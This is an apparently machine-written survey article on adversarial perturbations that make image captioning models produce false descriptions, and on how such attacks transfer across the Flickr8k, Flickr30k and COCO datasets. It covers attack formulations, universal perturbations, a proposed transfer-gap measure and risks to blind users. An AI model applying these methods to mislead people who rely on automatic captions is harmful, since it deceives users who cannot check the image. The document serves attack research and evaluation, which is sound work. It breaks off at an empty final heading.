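# Transferability of adversarial attacks across image captioning datasets

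## Captioning models and adversarial images

An image captioning model takes a picture and generates a sentence describing it, such as "a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court". A small, deliberate change to the picture's pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the model describe a completely different scene. The altered picture is called an *adversarial image*, and the change is called the *perturbation*.

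Researchers mostly test such attacks on a few public datasets of captioned photographs, chiefly Flickr8k, Flickr30k and MS COCO. An attack that works on one dataset may fail on another. How well it transfers depends partly on how the model processes images and how the attacker computed the perturbation.

### From picture to sentence

Nearly all captioning models have an encoder, which turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers that represent what the picture contains), and a decoder, which turns those vectors into words, one at a time. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) presented an early and widely copied model of this kind. Its encoder was a convolutional network, a neural network that scans a picture for local patterns, pretrained to classify photographs. Its decoder was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which keeps a running memory of the sentence and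 updates it after every word.

At each step the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. For a picture $I$ and a caption $S$, the word probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up:

$$\log p(S\mid I)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(S_t\mid I,S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

$S_0$ marks the start of the sentence and $S_N$ its end. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give a high probability to the captions that people wrote for the training pictures. To caption a new picture, the model searches for a likely sentence, and the version that Vinyals and colleagues tested kept the twenty best partial sentences at every step. Each word depends on the words before it, so one wrong word near the beginning can make later words wrong too.

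The Show and Tell decoder receives the image only once, before the first word. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) lets the decoder draw on the image before every word, using a mechanism called attention. The encoder keeps a separate vector $a_i$ for each region of the image. Before word $t$, the model computes a weight $\alpha_{ti}$ for each region from that region's vector and the decoder's current memory. The weights sum to one, and in the simpler of the paper's two variants the decoder receives the weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_{ti}a_i$. When the model writes "frisbee", most of the weight should fall on the region containing the frisbee. The weights therefore also provide a map of which regions mattered for which words, which an attacker can use.

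*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced both the encoder and the decoder with transformers, networks that rely on attention throughout. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and produces a vector for each, and the decoder uses these vectors to predict the next word. The training data also changed, with BLIP's basic version learning from 14 million pictures, most of them from the web. Web text often fails to describe the picture it accompanies (one example reads "from bridge near my house"), so Li and colleagues trained one module to write new captions for the web pictures and another to discard text that did not match. They then trained a new model on what remained, together with the human-written captions.

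The 14 million pictures include COCO, and the researchers tuned both modules on COCO captions. They tuned the finished model on COCO again before measuring its captions on that dataset. A model trained mostly on web data can therefore still learn a good deal from one benchmark, which matters whenever an attack on BLIP uses COCO pictures.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the next step, BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a large language model without changing the parameters of either. General multimodal models, the chat assistants that accept images as well as text, now write captions as one of many tasks.

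### The attack as an optimisation problem

Call the picture $x$, the perturbation $\delta$ and the captioning model under attack, the *victim model*, $f$. An untargeted attack looks for any wrong caption:

$$\max_{\delta}\;E\big(f(x+\delta),\,Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the set of human captions for the picture, and $E$ is some measure of how much the model's caption differs from them. The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any colour value, and its limit $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. A pixel's red, green and blue values range from 0 to 255, so a budget of 12/255 lets each value change by at most 12.

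In a targeted attack the attacker picks a caption $S^*$ in advance and makes it as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\log p(S^*\mid x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The attack works on the same quantity that training increases, but it changes the picture's pixel values instead of the model's parameters. Both usually follow the gradient, which gives the direction of adjustment that changes the quantity fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and computes the gradient again, often hundreds of times.

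Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, presented what they believed to be the first such attack on captioning, under the name Show-and-Fool. Instead of a fixed budget they put a price on distortion:

$$\min_{\delta}\;c\cdot\text{loss}(x+\delta)+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The loss is low when the model scores the target caption highly, and the second term adds up the squared changes to all the pixels. A larger $c$ makes success more likely but increases the distortion, so the method searches for a suitable $c$ for each picture. On 1,000 COCO pictures, the method made Show and Tell produce the exact target caption in 95.8% of cases. In one example, a picture of a man with a tennis racquet was captioned as a woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom. In an easier variant, the caption only had to contain certain words, in any position, and the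 success rate was 97.1% for one word and 96.0% for three.

Two details of the set-up helped the attack reach these very high numbers. The target captions were sentences that Show and Tell had generated for other COCO images, so the attack never had to make the model produce a sentence unlike its own. The attack also penalized distortion without capping it, so the size of the perturbation varies from image to image, which makes the 95.8% hard to compare with a success rate at a fixed $\varepsilon$.

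A budget can also limit how many pixels or patches an attack changes. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) altered 500 pixels per picture against Show, Attend and Tell, and 1,000 against BLIP, changing each colour value by up to 50. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changed only 3, 5 or 7 of 577 patches in most tests, at most about 1.2% of the picture. A "small" perturbation can therefore be either a faint change across the whole picture or a few conspicuous patches, and success with one kind does not show that an attack would succeed with the other.

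Many sentences can describe the same picture correctly, so an attack can change a caption without making it false, or make only one word wrong. Captions can therefore be wrong to different degrees, unlike a classifier's labels, and researchers commonly measure the error by how much wording a caption shares with a reference sentence. Chen and colleagues found that in the 4.2% of attempts that missed the exact target caption, the results still shared much of its wording. They also tried two attacks from image classification on the type of convolutional network that Show and Tell uses as its encoder. Both attacks changed the predicted class every time, but the caption contained a word for the new class, or for one of its broader categories, in only 34.5% of cases with one attack and 22.4% with the other, so fooling a classifier does not reliably fool the captioning model built around it.

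### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has access to the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. CaptionFool and the basic form of Show-and-Fool are both white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can at most submit images to the model and read the captions it returns.

AICAttack keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines old ones to form new ones, and retains those that lower the BLEU score of the victim model's caption (BLEU measures overlap with human captions). It selects which pixels to alter using an attention map from a captioning network such as Show, Attend and Tell. This network only guides the choice of pixels, whereas a *surrogate model* is a network that the attacker can inspect and use to compute the perturbation itself.

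The attention guidance helped more against BLIP than against Show, Attend and Tell. On COCO images, the guided attack lowered the BLEU-2 score of Show, Attend and Tell by 0.188, compared with 0.179 for an attack on randomly chosen pixels. For BLIP, the reductions were 0.104 and 0.073. The BLIP comparison is also cleaner, because an attention map taken from the attacked model itself would give the attack inside information.

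More often the attacker computes the whole perturbation on the surrogate and then gives the finished adversarial image to the victim. Chen and colleagues tried this with Show and Tell as the surrogate and Show, Attend and Tell as the victim. They compared the victim's new caption with its caption for the clean picture and with the attacker's target, using BLEU-1, which counts shared single words:

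| Setting | Overlap with the clean caption | Overlap with the target | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.474 | 0.395 | 3.3 |
| Strongest | 0.339 | 0.534 | 21.8 |

Agreement between the two models was only 0.649 even on clean pictures, so 0.534 is a strong result. However, it required more distortion than the white-box attack, which needed an average of just 2.2. The conditions also favoured transfer, since both models used the same encoder design and were trained on COCO, and the test pictures came from COCO as well. Because only the model changed, the experiment doesn't show whether attacks transfer across datasets.

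### One picture at a time, or many

Show-and-Fool computes a new perturbation for each image. The perturbation fits that image closely, but takes about 38 seconds to compute on the GPU that Chen and colleagues used.

A *universal perturbation* is one fixed pattern meant to work on any picture. Parekh takes the idea from work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) on image classifiers, who looked for a single change that would alter the predicted class of most natural images. For captions, the attacker adds up the loss over a set of pictures $X$:

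$$\min_{\delta,\,M}\;\sum_{x\in X}L\big(f(x+\delta\odot M),\,S^*\big)$$

$L$ is low when the target caption is probable. $M$ is a mask, equal to 1 in the patches that the perturbation may change and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Parekh chose the patches that the model attended to most often across the set of 20 Flickr photographs. Because $\delta$ must lower the sum over all 20, it cannot depend too heavily on the details of any one. The attacker hopes that $\delta$ will therefore also work on pictures outside $X$, but this needs testing because $X$ is so small.

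The attacker can instead train a second neural network, a generator, to produce perturbations. The generator $G$ receives a picture and returns a perturbation $G(x)$ for it:

$$\max_{G}\;\sum_{x\in X}E\big(f(x+G(x)),\,Y_x\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|G(x)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

$Y_x$ stands for the human captions of picture $x$. Generators of adversarial perturbations take time to train, and Li and colleagues note in the AICAttack paper that generative adversarial networks, a common design for these generators, are often unstable to train. Once trained, a generator needs only one pass per picture, and it can adapt the perturbation to the picture's content, whereas a universal perturbation is the same for every picture.

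Both methods learn from a *source dataset*, the set $X$, and researchers then score them on a *test dataset*, which may come from a different collection. An attack that optimises each picture separately has no source dataset. Its results can differ between Flickr8k and COCO, but it doesn't use anything it learned on one collection to attack the other.

### Why the dataset matters to a user

People who depend on automatic captions receive pictures from others, and an attacker who prepares a perturbation in advance has not seen those pictures. A high success rate on COCO overstates the danger to these people if the perturbation works only on pictures like those used to create it, and understates the danger if the pictures they receive are easier to disturb than COCO photographs.

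The everyday pictures that blind people need described are not always photographs. Christensen (2025), in *NVDA 64-bit with on-device image description alpha build now available*, announced a test version of NVDA, NV Access's program for reading out the contents of a Windows computer. It includes a small captioning model that runs on the user's own machine. One tester gave the model a picture received over WhatsApp and got "A man looking at his cellphone". Be My AI, another description tool, identified the same picture as a screenshot of a Facebook feed and read out a post warning drivers about people throwing rocks from a bridge. When a second tester asked about a web page, the model described it as a blue water bottle.

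Nobody had attacked these pictures. The developers put the words "Could be" in front of every description, and their note on the change, NVDA's *Add warnings to AI image descriptions*, reports false content "especially when used on material other than photographs". The kind of picture probably doesn't fully explain the errors, since Be My AI handled the same screenshot and the local model was small. Christensen (2026), in *In-Process is out*, explained that the feature was not ready for NVDA 2026.1 because testers had found it inaccurate, and pointed users to add-ons that generally send the picture to an outside service. BLIP, a victim model in both the CaptionFool and AICAttack experiments, has also reached blind users through an NVDA add-on called XPoseImageCaptioner. The NVDA add-on site warns users not to rely on its captions where the risk is high.

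## What transfer across datasets can mean

Researchers who say that an adversarial attack transfers usually mean that a perturbation computed on one model also fools another. *GhostPrompt* (2026), a paper on adversarial text prompts, describes the field this way and treats transfer between inputs as a related but separate line of work. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, distinguish three kinds of transfer for models that accept both images and text: between models, between images, and between the text prompts that accompany an image. None of these is the same as transfer between datasets. For example, a universal perturbation that works on thousands of COCO images has transferred between images, even though all of them come from one dataset.

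Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, come closer. They separate transfer to new pictures within a dataset from transfer to other datasets, and both from transfer to other models and tasks. But datasets are also used to train captioning models, and researchers often compare results on two datasets without reusing any perturbation. "This attack transfers from Flickr30k to COCO" can therefore mean at least four things, each of which needs its own experiment.

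### Four claims

*Repetition* means that an attack method works on two datasets when the attacker optimises it afresh on each one's images. Only the search procedure carries over. Li and colleagues ran AICAttack this way on COCO and Flickr8k. Repetition is good evidence that a method doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one dataset, but it doesn't help an attacker who has to prepare the perturbation before seeing the image.

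That attacker needs *picture transfer*, which means learning a universal perturbation, or training a generator, on pictures from a source dataset $S$ and applying it to pictures from a test dataset $T$. The victim model stays the same.

In *victim transfer*, the pictures stay the same and the victim's training dataset changes. An attacker might develop an attack against a captioning model trained on COCO, then use it on a model of the same design trained on Flickr30k. This resembles transfer between models because the two victims have different parameters, but here the difference comes only from the training data. If the design changes too, the experiment can't show which change mattered.

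The training dataset affects captions even without an attack. Vinyals and colleagues found that training on Flickr30k instead of Flickr8k improved results by 4 BLEU points. One group created both datasets, and Flickr30k has about four times as much training data. COCO is about five times larger than Flickr30k, but training on it lowered all the BLEU scores by 10 points. Vinyals and colleagues thought differences in vocabulary were a likely cause, because COCO's creators collected their captions differently. An attack on these models would start from different clean scores, so a lower score under attack would not by itself mean that one model was easier to fool.

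*Prediction* is the claim that results on one dataset can be used to predict results on another. If five attacks rank in the same order on Flickr8k and COCO, a researcher could choose the best one for COCO using Flickr8k alone. This could be true even if the attacker optimises every attack afresh and never reuses a perturbation across datasets. A single perturbation that works on both datasets is weak evidence for prediction, which depends on a pattern across many attacks or many victims.

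Huang and colleagues learned one universal perturbation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs for training classifiers, and applied it to pictures from several other datasets. It lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr score by 64.1% on COCO and 52.8% on Flickr30k (CIDEr measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive wording). These results show picture transfer from ImageNet to COCO and to Flickr30k. They could easily be mistaken for evidence of transfer between COCO and Flickr30k, but the perturbation was learned on neither.

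### The dataset transfer gap

Write $A(S\to T)$ for the success of an attack learned on the training pictures of $S$ and tested on pictures from $T$. The *dataset transfer gap* is the success that the attacker loses by learning on the wrong dataset:

$$G(S\to T)=A(T\to T)-A(S\to T)$$

Both terms use the same victim, perturbation budget and test pictures. The term $A(T\to T)$ is the *in-domain control*. It uses a perturbation learned on $T$'s training split and never on the test pictures, because training on the test pictures would give the control an extra advantage.

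Without the control, a researcher can only compare $A(S\to S)$ with $A(S\to T)$. Suppose that an attack learned on Flickr30k succeeds on 70% of Flickr30k pictures and 50% of COCO pictures. The attack may have transferred badly, or COCO pictures may simply be harder to attack. If an attack learned on COCO also succeeds on only 50% of COCO pictures, changing the source dataset cost nothing. If it succeeds on 80%, the gap is 30 percentage points. In general, the visible fall has two parts:

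$$A(S\to S)-A(S\to T)=\big[A(S\to S)-A(T\to T)\big]+G(S\to T)$$

The bracket compares the two datasets when each attack is at home, and only the remainder is a loss from transfer.

Keeping the victim and the test pictures fixed also simplifies the scoring. Huang and colleagues measure success as the relative drop, which is the fall in score divided by the clean score. Both terms of the gap then have the same clean score $c$, so the gap is $(s_S-s_T)/c$, where $s_S$ and $s_T$ are the scores under the two attacks. A comparison between two test datasets would have two different clean scores.

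Published results often lack a control for the change of dataset. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) learned universal perturbations on Flickr30k using CLIP or ALBEF, two models that match pictures with text, then tested them on BLIP as it captioned COCO pictures. BLIP's CIDEr score fell from 131.38 to 106.60 with the perturbation from CLIP and to 108.19 with the one from ALBEF, relative drops of about 19% and 18%. The dataset, model and task all changed at once, and Zhang and colleagues give all three as reasons why the attacks weakened. Repeating the training on COCO's training pictures, again with CLIP and ALBEF, would show how much of the loss came from the dataset.

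*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) describes a similar test with no reported change of dataset. The researchers computed adversarial images on ALBEF and used them against BLIP on COCO. They used a different attack, so their result can't serve as the missing control.

Huang and colleagues report figures from which one can calculate a gap, though for retrieval rather than captioning. In retrieval, a model has to find the right caption for a picture, or the right picture for a caption. They tested universal perturbations that an earlier method, C-PGC, had learned on either Flickr30k or COCO, and scored all of them on COCO. Each row of the table names the surrogate encoder on which C-PGC learned the perturbation and gives the relative drop in per cent, averaged over nine victim encoders.

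| Surrogate and task | Learned on Flickr30k | Learned on COCO (control) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, finding the caption | 21.3 | 24.3 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-101, finding the picture | 15.7 | 17.9 | 2.2 |
| ViT-B/16, finding the caption | 43.8 | 39.0 | −4.8 |
| ViT-B/16, finding the picture | 35.7 | 33.8 | −1.9 |

With the ViT-B/16 surrogate, the gap is negative, so the perturbation from the other dataset did more damage than the one from COCO. Each figure comes from a single perturbation, and a second run of the same method might shift it by a few points. The surrogate also mattered far more than the source dataset. Replacing ResNet-101 with ViT-B/16 raised the drop by 14.7 to 22.5 points, while changing the dataset moved it by at most 4.8.

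A negative gap is possible because a source dataset can be good or bad for learning perturbations in general, whatever the test pictures are. A simple model separates this from the advantage of being at home:

$$A(S\to T)=m+q_S+d_T+h\cdot[S=T]$$

Here $m$ is an overall average, $q_S$ is how good $S$ is as a source, $d_T$ is how easy $T$'s pictures are to attack, and $h$ is the extra success when the source and test datasets are the same. Substituting this into the definition gives $G(S\to T)=q_T-q_S+h$. The gap therefore still depends on how good each dataset is as a source, but not on how easy the test pictures are to attack. If Flickr30k is a better source than COCO by more than $h$, the gap from Flickr30k to COCO is negative.

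Researchers can separate $q$ from $h$ with a full grid of experiments, in which every dataset serves as both source and test, but not with a single test dataset. For two datasets, the grid takes four experiments. The two gaps are $q_T-q_S+h$ and $q_S-q_T+h$, so their average is $h$. The C-PGC figures cover only the COCO half of the grid. With three or more datasets, researchers can also check whether the simple model fits. It would fail, for instance, if Flickr8k and Flickr30k were good sources for each other but poor ones for COCO.

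### How the definition of success changes the result

Show-and-Fool tested transfer between captioning models on the same dataset, but Chen and colleagues had to resolve a problem that also arises when the dataset changes. Two models often describe the same clean image in different words, so the second model may not produce the attacker's target sentence even when the perturbation has affected it as intended.

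They called this difference *model mismatch* and measured it by having both models caption the same 1,000 clean pictures. The two models' captions had a BLEU-4 overlap of 0.352 (BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words). They counted an adversarial image as transferable if the second model's caption was similar to the target, even if the wording differed. In one example, the clean picture showed a bathroom, the target was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and the second model wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air".

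The second model's captions had a BLEU-4 overlap with the target of 0.109 at the weakest setting and 0.245 at the strongest. Chen and colleagues considered 0.245 close to the mismatch of 0.352 and called the perturbations highly transferable. That is somewhat generous, because even unrelated captions share some wording. The second model's captions before and after the strongest attack still had an overlap of 0.066, which gives a rough floor. The strongest setting covered about 63% of the distance from this floor to the mismatch value, and the weakest about 15%. BLEU-1 gives nearly the same results, 63% and 18%.

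Xu, Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019). They tested two attack methods in both directions between each pair of three captioning models (Show and Tell; Show, Attend and Tell; and SCST), for a total of twelve combinations. An attack succeeded only if the second model produced the exact target caption. The highest success rate was 2.3%, from Show, Attend and Tell to SCST, and ten of the twelve rates were below 0.3%. One of the methods produced the exact caption in up to 98.7% of cases when it attacked Show, Attend and Tell directly with full access to the model.

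Much of the contrast comes from how the papers define success. The surfboard caption counts as transfer under Chen and colleagues' definition but as failure under Xu and colleagues'. An exact-match test should be judged against how often two models write identical captions for a clean picture, which a BLEU-4 overlap of 0.352 suggests is uncommon. Xu and colleagues similarly note that different models are likely to caption even an unaltered picture differently, so different captions for an adversarial image are no surprise.

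The definition may not fully explain the difference. Xu and colleagues also report precision and recall, which count partial matches with the target caption, and these were only about 0.17 to 0.30. For most pairs of models they were below 0.2, which may reflect little more than the wording that any two captions share. Xu and colleagues also used smaller perturbations, with an average size of 3.6 to 5.2, against 21.8 in Show-and-Fool's strongest setting. But size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Show-and-Fool reached a BLEU-1 overlap of 0.462 with the target at a size of 4.3. The sizes are comparable only if both teams scaled pixel values in the same way.

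The success criterion can also distort a dataset transfer gap. Suppose a researcher tests targeted attacks on a black-box victim and requires the exact caption. The in-domain control might succeed in 2% of cases and the attack from another dataset in none. The gap would be only 2 points, which looks like excellent transfer although nothing transferred. A very loose criterion causes the same problem. Mittal and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful if the output differs at all from the output for the clean image. Under that rule, both attacks might succeed almost every time, and the gap would again be close to zero. A gap is therefore informative only alongside the two success rates behind it.

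### Hard cases

Perturbations made for a single picture fit the definitions less neatly, because whether they have a source dataset depends on whether the attacker reuses them. Huang and colleagues say that such perturbations can't transfer across datasets because they are tailored to individual pictures. This is right about how people use them, since running Show-and-Fool on COCO and then on Flickr30k would only repeat the attack. But an attacker could also add one picture's perturbation to another picture. It would then be a universal perturbation with a source dataset of one picture, and would presumably work poorly. Parekh's 20 Flickr photographs are a less extreme case of the same thing.

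If researchers fine-tune the victim on the test dataset, as BLIP's developers did with COCO, the gap is still valid because both of its terms use the same tuned victim. However, it describes only victims tuned this way. Comparisons between test datasets are harder to interpret if researchers tune one copy of the victim on COCO and another on Flickr30k. Switching test datasets then changes both the victim and the pictures, so the comparison mixes picture transfer with victim transfer.

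Tuning also changes the clean score. In *Show, Adapt and Tell* (2017), a captioning model trained on COCO had a CIDEr score of 25.3 on Flickr30k, and further training on Flickr30k raised it to 35.9. If an attack pushed both versions down to 10, the relative drop would be 60% for the first and 72% for the second, so the tuned model would look more vulnerable even though both would caption equally badly.

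The surrogate may also have been trained on the test dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) trained UNITER, a general image-and-text model, on four datasets, including COCO. If an attacker used such a model as the surrogate and learned a perturbation on Flickr30k, the result would be labelled "Flickr30k to COCO", even though COCO had already shaped the gradients the attacker followed. The in-domain control would use the same surrogate, so the gap would still measure the effect of changing the source pictures, but it would not show how an attacker would fare without any access to COCO.

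It is unclear how much this matters for attacks. The effect on ordinary performance in UNITER was small. Pretraining on COCO and Visual Genome, whose pictures resemble those in the test tasks, gave a combined score of 400.93 over several benchmarks, and pretraining on two other collections gave 396.91. The difference could be larger or smaller for an attacker's surrogate. A direct test would repeat the attack with two surrogates of the same design, only one of them trained on COCO.

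Finally, two datasets may contain the same photographs. COCO and Flickr30k both took their images from Flickr, and the UNITER researchers removed 222 pictures from their training data after matching web addresses. *RELAY* (2026), a paper on training image and text encoders, describes a check for matching Flickr photo numbers and identical files. The check misses near-duplicates, such as a second photograph of the same scene, and the paper warns that public images may still have appeared in the underlying model's pretraining data.

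For COCO and Flickr30k, the effect on an attack's success rate should be small. Even if all 222 pictures were in a test set of 5,000, they would make up only 4.4% of it and could change the success rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. The problem is more serious for Flickr8k and Flickr30k, because Flickr30k is an extension of Flickr8k (*Survey of Visual-Semantic Embedding Methods for Zero-Shot Image Retrieval*, 2021). According to the same survey, researchers commonly train on 28,000 to 29,783 of Flickr30k's 31,783 pictures, or 88% to 94%. If Flickr30k kept Flickr8k's photographs but ignored its splits, roughly nine in ten of Flickr8k's test pictures would be among those on which the attacker learned the perturbation. High success from Flickr30k to Flickr8k would then be weak evidence of success on unseen pictures, unless the researchers had first removed the shared photographs from the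 source dataset.

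## How the standard captioning datasets differ

Flickr8k, Flickr30k and MS COCO (Common Objects in Context) all consist of photographs from Flickr with captions by paid crowdworkers. They differ in what their photographs were chosen to show, and later datasets differ from these three even more.

### The three standard datasets

For Flickr8k, the earliest of these datasets, Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013), in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, wanted captions that describe what a picture shows, which most text published alongside pictures doesn't do. People who caption their own photographs tend to add what a viewer couldn't see, such as a friend's name or the reason for a trip. The researchers therefore hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and told them nothing about the context of each picture. Workers had to be in the United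 States and pass a short spelling and grammar test. Each picture received five captions.

Flickr8k's 8,092 photographs come from six Flickr groups, with names such as "Dogs in Action" and "Wild-Child (Kids in Action)". Hodosh and colleagues selected them by hand to cover a variety of scenes, and the pictures focus on people or animals, mainly dogs, doing something. The captions average 11.8 words. About 21% have no verb or only common ones such as "sit" and "stand", compared with 40% in the researchers' earlier collection of 1,000 more static pictures. A typical caption is "Bike rider jumping obstacles."

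*From image descriptions to visual denotations* (Young, Lai and colleagues, 2014) introduced Flickr30k as part of a study of meaning. The paper treats the meaning of a phrase such as "two dogs running" as the set of pictures it describes, which required many more pictures than Flickr8k had. Flickr30k has 31,783 photographs with five captions each, or 158,915 captions in total. The paper describes it as an extension of Flickr8k and says the new pictures focus on people in everyday activities and events, so dogs probably make up a smaller share of Flickr30k than of Flickr8k.

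COCO's pictures come from Flickr searches for pairs of object categories from a list of 80, and for various types of scene. The searches were meant to find pictures of several objects in their natural surroundings. A COCO picture can therefore show a bus beside a tall building, or a bunk bed, with nobody in it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, asked workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. The workers had to leave out unimportant details, proper names and guesses about what had happened before or would happen next. Each picture has five captions, except for 5,000 randomly chosen test pictures that have 40.

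COCO's captions also have a larger vocabulary, though the published counts exaggerate the difference. Hodosh and colleagues counted 1,928 words that appeared at least five times in Flickr8k's training captions. *Image Captioning with Object Detection and Localization* (2017) gives 10,020 for COCO with the same minimum. The Flickr8k count leaves out common function words and merges forms such as "dog" and "dogs". COCO also has about twenty times as many captions, so far more rare words reach the minimum.

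The usual training, validation and test splits also need some care. Hodosh and colleagues split Flickr8k themselves. Flickr30k was released undivided, and other researchers split it later (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*). One common split, given in LIUM's *Multi30k Dataset*, a page about a version of Flickr30k with translated captions, leaves out 769 of the 31,783 pictures. COCO has an official test set, but its captions are private, so most researchers pool the official training and validation pictures and set aside 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

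| | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 8,092 | 31,783 | 123,287 with public captions, 40,775 in the official test set |
| Selection | By hand from six Flickr groups | Flickr8k plus new pictures of people | Flickr searches for objects and scenes |
| Typical content | People and dogs in action | People in everyday activities | Several everyday objects together |
| Captions per picture | 5 | 5 | 5, or 40 for 5,000 test pictures |
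| Usual training pictures | 6,000 | 29,000 | 113,287 |
| Usual validation pictures | 1,000 | 1,014 | 5,000 |
| Usual test pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

COCO's 2017 release divides the pictures differently from the 2014 release, and Ramos and colleagues note that its training set includes the 2014 validation pictures. A perturbation learned on the 2017 training set and scored on the usual 5,000 test pictures would probably be tested mostly on pictures used to learn it. Using that score as the in-domain control would make the transfer gap between datasets look too large.

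### The distance between COCO and the Flickr datasets

All three datasets take their photographs from Flickr, so moving an attack between them may be a smaller shift than their names suggest. Photographs uploaded within a few years of each other were probably taken with similar cameras and have similar resolutions and file compression. Because a perturbation changes pixels, these shared properties could help it transfer even when the subject of the picture changes. But a perturbation learned on pictures of people might rely on how the victim model recognises people, and would then have less effect on a picture of a bunk bed.

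The captions may also be more similar than they first appear. Chen and colleagues write that their procedure for COCO took significant inspiration from the two Flickr projects, and they used the same marketplace. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that differences in caption collection hurt their COCO-trained model, but some of the difference in vocabulary may come from the pictures, since describing a collection built around 80 kinds of object takes different words from describing one built around action.

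Differences in captions change the references used to score the victim model's output and, with some methods, the perturbation itself. Zhang and colleagues, for example, learn a perturbation that moves the encoder's representation of a picture away from those of the clean picture and its caption. With that method, switching from Flickr30k to COCO changes both the pictures and the captions that guide the attack. A method that uses only pictures could isolate the effect of the pictures.

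### Photographs shared by Flickr8k and Flickr30k

Flickr8k and Flickr30k are much harder to treat as separate datasets. Young and colleagues describe Flickr30k as an extension of Flickr8k with "new images and captions" added, which implies that it contains the Flickr8k photographs. If it kept all 8,092, they make up about a quarter of Flickr30k. But neither that description nor the sizes of the usual splits show whether Flickr30k's training set includes Flickr8k's test images.

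If whoever divided Flickr30k ignored the Flickr8k splits, the earlier estimate of nine in ten applies, and about 910 of Flickr8k's 1,000 test pictures should be in the usual Flickr30k training set. Flickr8k's training set should contain far fewer of Flickr30k's 1,000 test pictures, about 190, because its 6,000 pictures are only 19% of Flickr30k.

To see what this does to an attack's measured success, let $w$ be the share of test pictures that the attacker also used for learning. Let $a$ be the success rate on unseen pictures and $b$ the rate on pictures already used:

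$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-w)\,a+w\,b=a+w\,(b-a)$$

Suppose an attack does 10 percentage points better on pictures it was trained on. The overlap between the datasets would then add about 9 points to its result when it is transferred from Flickr30k to Flickr8k, but only about 2 points in the other direction. An attack trained on Flickr8k's own training pictures would gain nothing, so the measured transfer gap from Flickr30k to Flickr8k would be about 9 points too small. The gap could even be negative when Flickr30k is not the better source.

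The 10 points are only an illustration. A universal perturbation learned on 29,000 pictures can't adapt much to any one of them, so $b$ and $a$ may be close. A generator has far more parameters and could memorise more. Researchers could use the check for matching photo numbers in *RELAY* to remove the shared photographs before learning either attack.

### Datasets that depart from the standard three

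According to Simons, Gurari and Fleischmann (2020), researchers have built many newer captioning datasets mainly to train algorithms to handle more varied pictures and uses. Three of these datasets take quite different approaches to captioning.

nocaps tests whether models can describe objects that don't appear in COCO's captions. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has ten captions per picture. In one example they describe a Dutch baby pancake with burnt edges. Each picture also has an identifier from Open Images, a collection of about two million photographs for training and testing image classifiers and object detectors. The additional captions complicate comparisons with COCO, because CIDEr depends on the set of reference captions.

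TextCaps also takes its pictures from Open Images, but a good caption has to include the text visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign. Ramos and colleagues count 25,119 training and 3,353 test pictures. An attack could make the caption wrong by changing one word that the model reads, even if the description of the scene stays intact.

COCO's photographs come from Flickr, as do those in Open Images, which supplies the images for nocaps and TextCaps. Transferring an attack from COCO to nocaps or TextCaps therefore changes the objects or the task, but not the site the photographs come from. Any drop in success would be easier to attribute to the content or the task than if the site had changed too. A researcher could also train an attack on other Open Images photographs as an in-domain control for nocaps, provided the method doesn't need captions.

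VizWiz-Captions uses photographs taken by blind people. Someone who can't see the screen can't easily check whether the object is in the frame or in focus, so these pictures are likely to differ from photographs that people chose to share on Flickr. They are also closer to the pictures that blind people need described.

The largest collections take both pictures and text from the web. Their text is often *alt text*, the short description that a web page can attach to a picture for people who can't see it. Conceptual Captions has about 3.3 million pictures with alt text, and LAION has about 407 million. These collections change as links stop working. Ramos and colleagues could download only 2,874,229 training pictures from Conceptual Captions, so two attackers who report the same source dataset may have trained on different pictures.

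Captions written by web users can be poor references for evaluating a captioning model. Hodosh and colleagues checked 100 random captions from the SBU Captioned Photo Dataset, which contains one million Flickr photographs with their owners' captions. Of the 100, 67 gave information that nobody could get from the picture, and another 23 described only a small detail or made some other kind of comment. One owner had written "I don't chew up the couch and pee in the kitchen mama!" A model that correctly described the picture would score badly against that caption even without an attack.

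Bad captions make raw web collections better suited to learning attacks than to testing them. A method that uses only the pictures can ignore the captions, and Huang and colleagues learned a universal perturbation on ImageNet, which has none. As a source for attacks, SBU would also differ more from the target datasets than its origin on Flickr suggests, since 60 of the 100 SBU pictures that Hodosh and colleagues examined showed no people or animals.

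### Which datasets attack papers use

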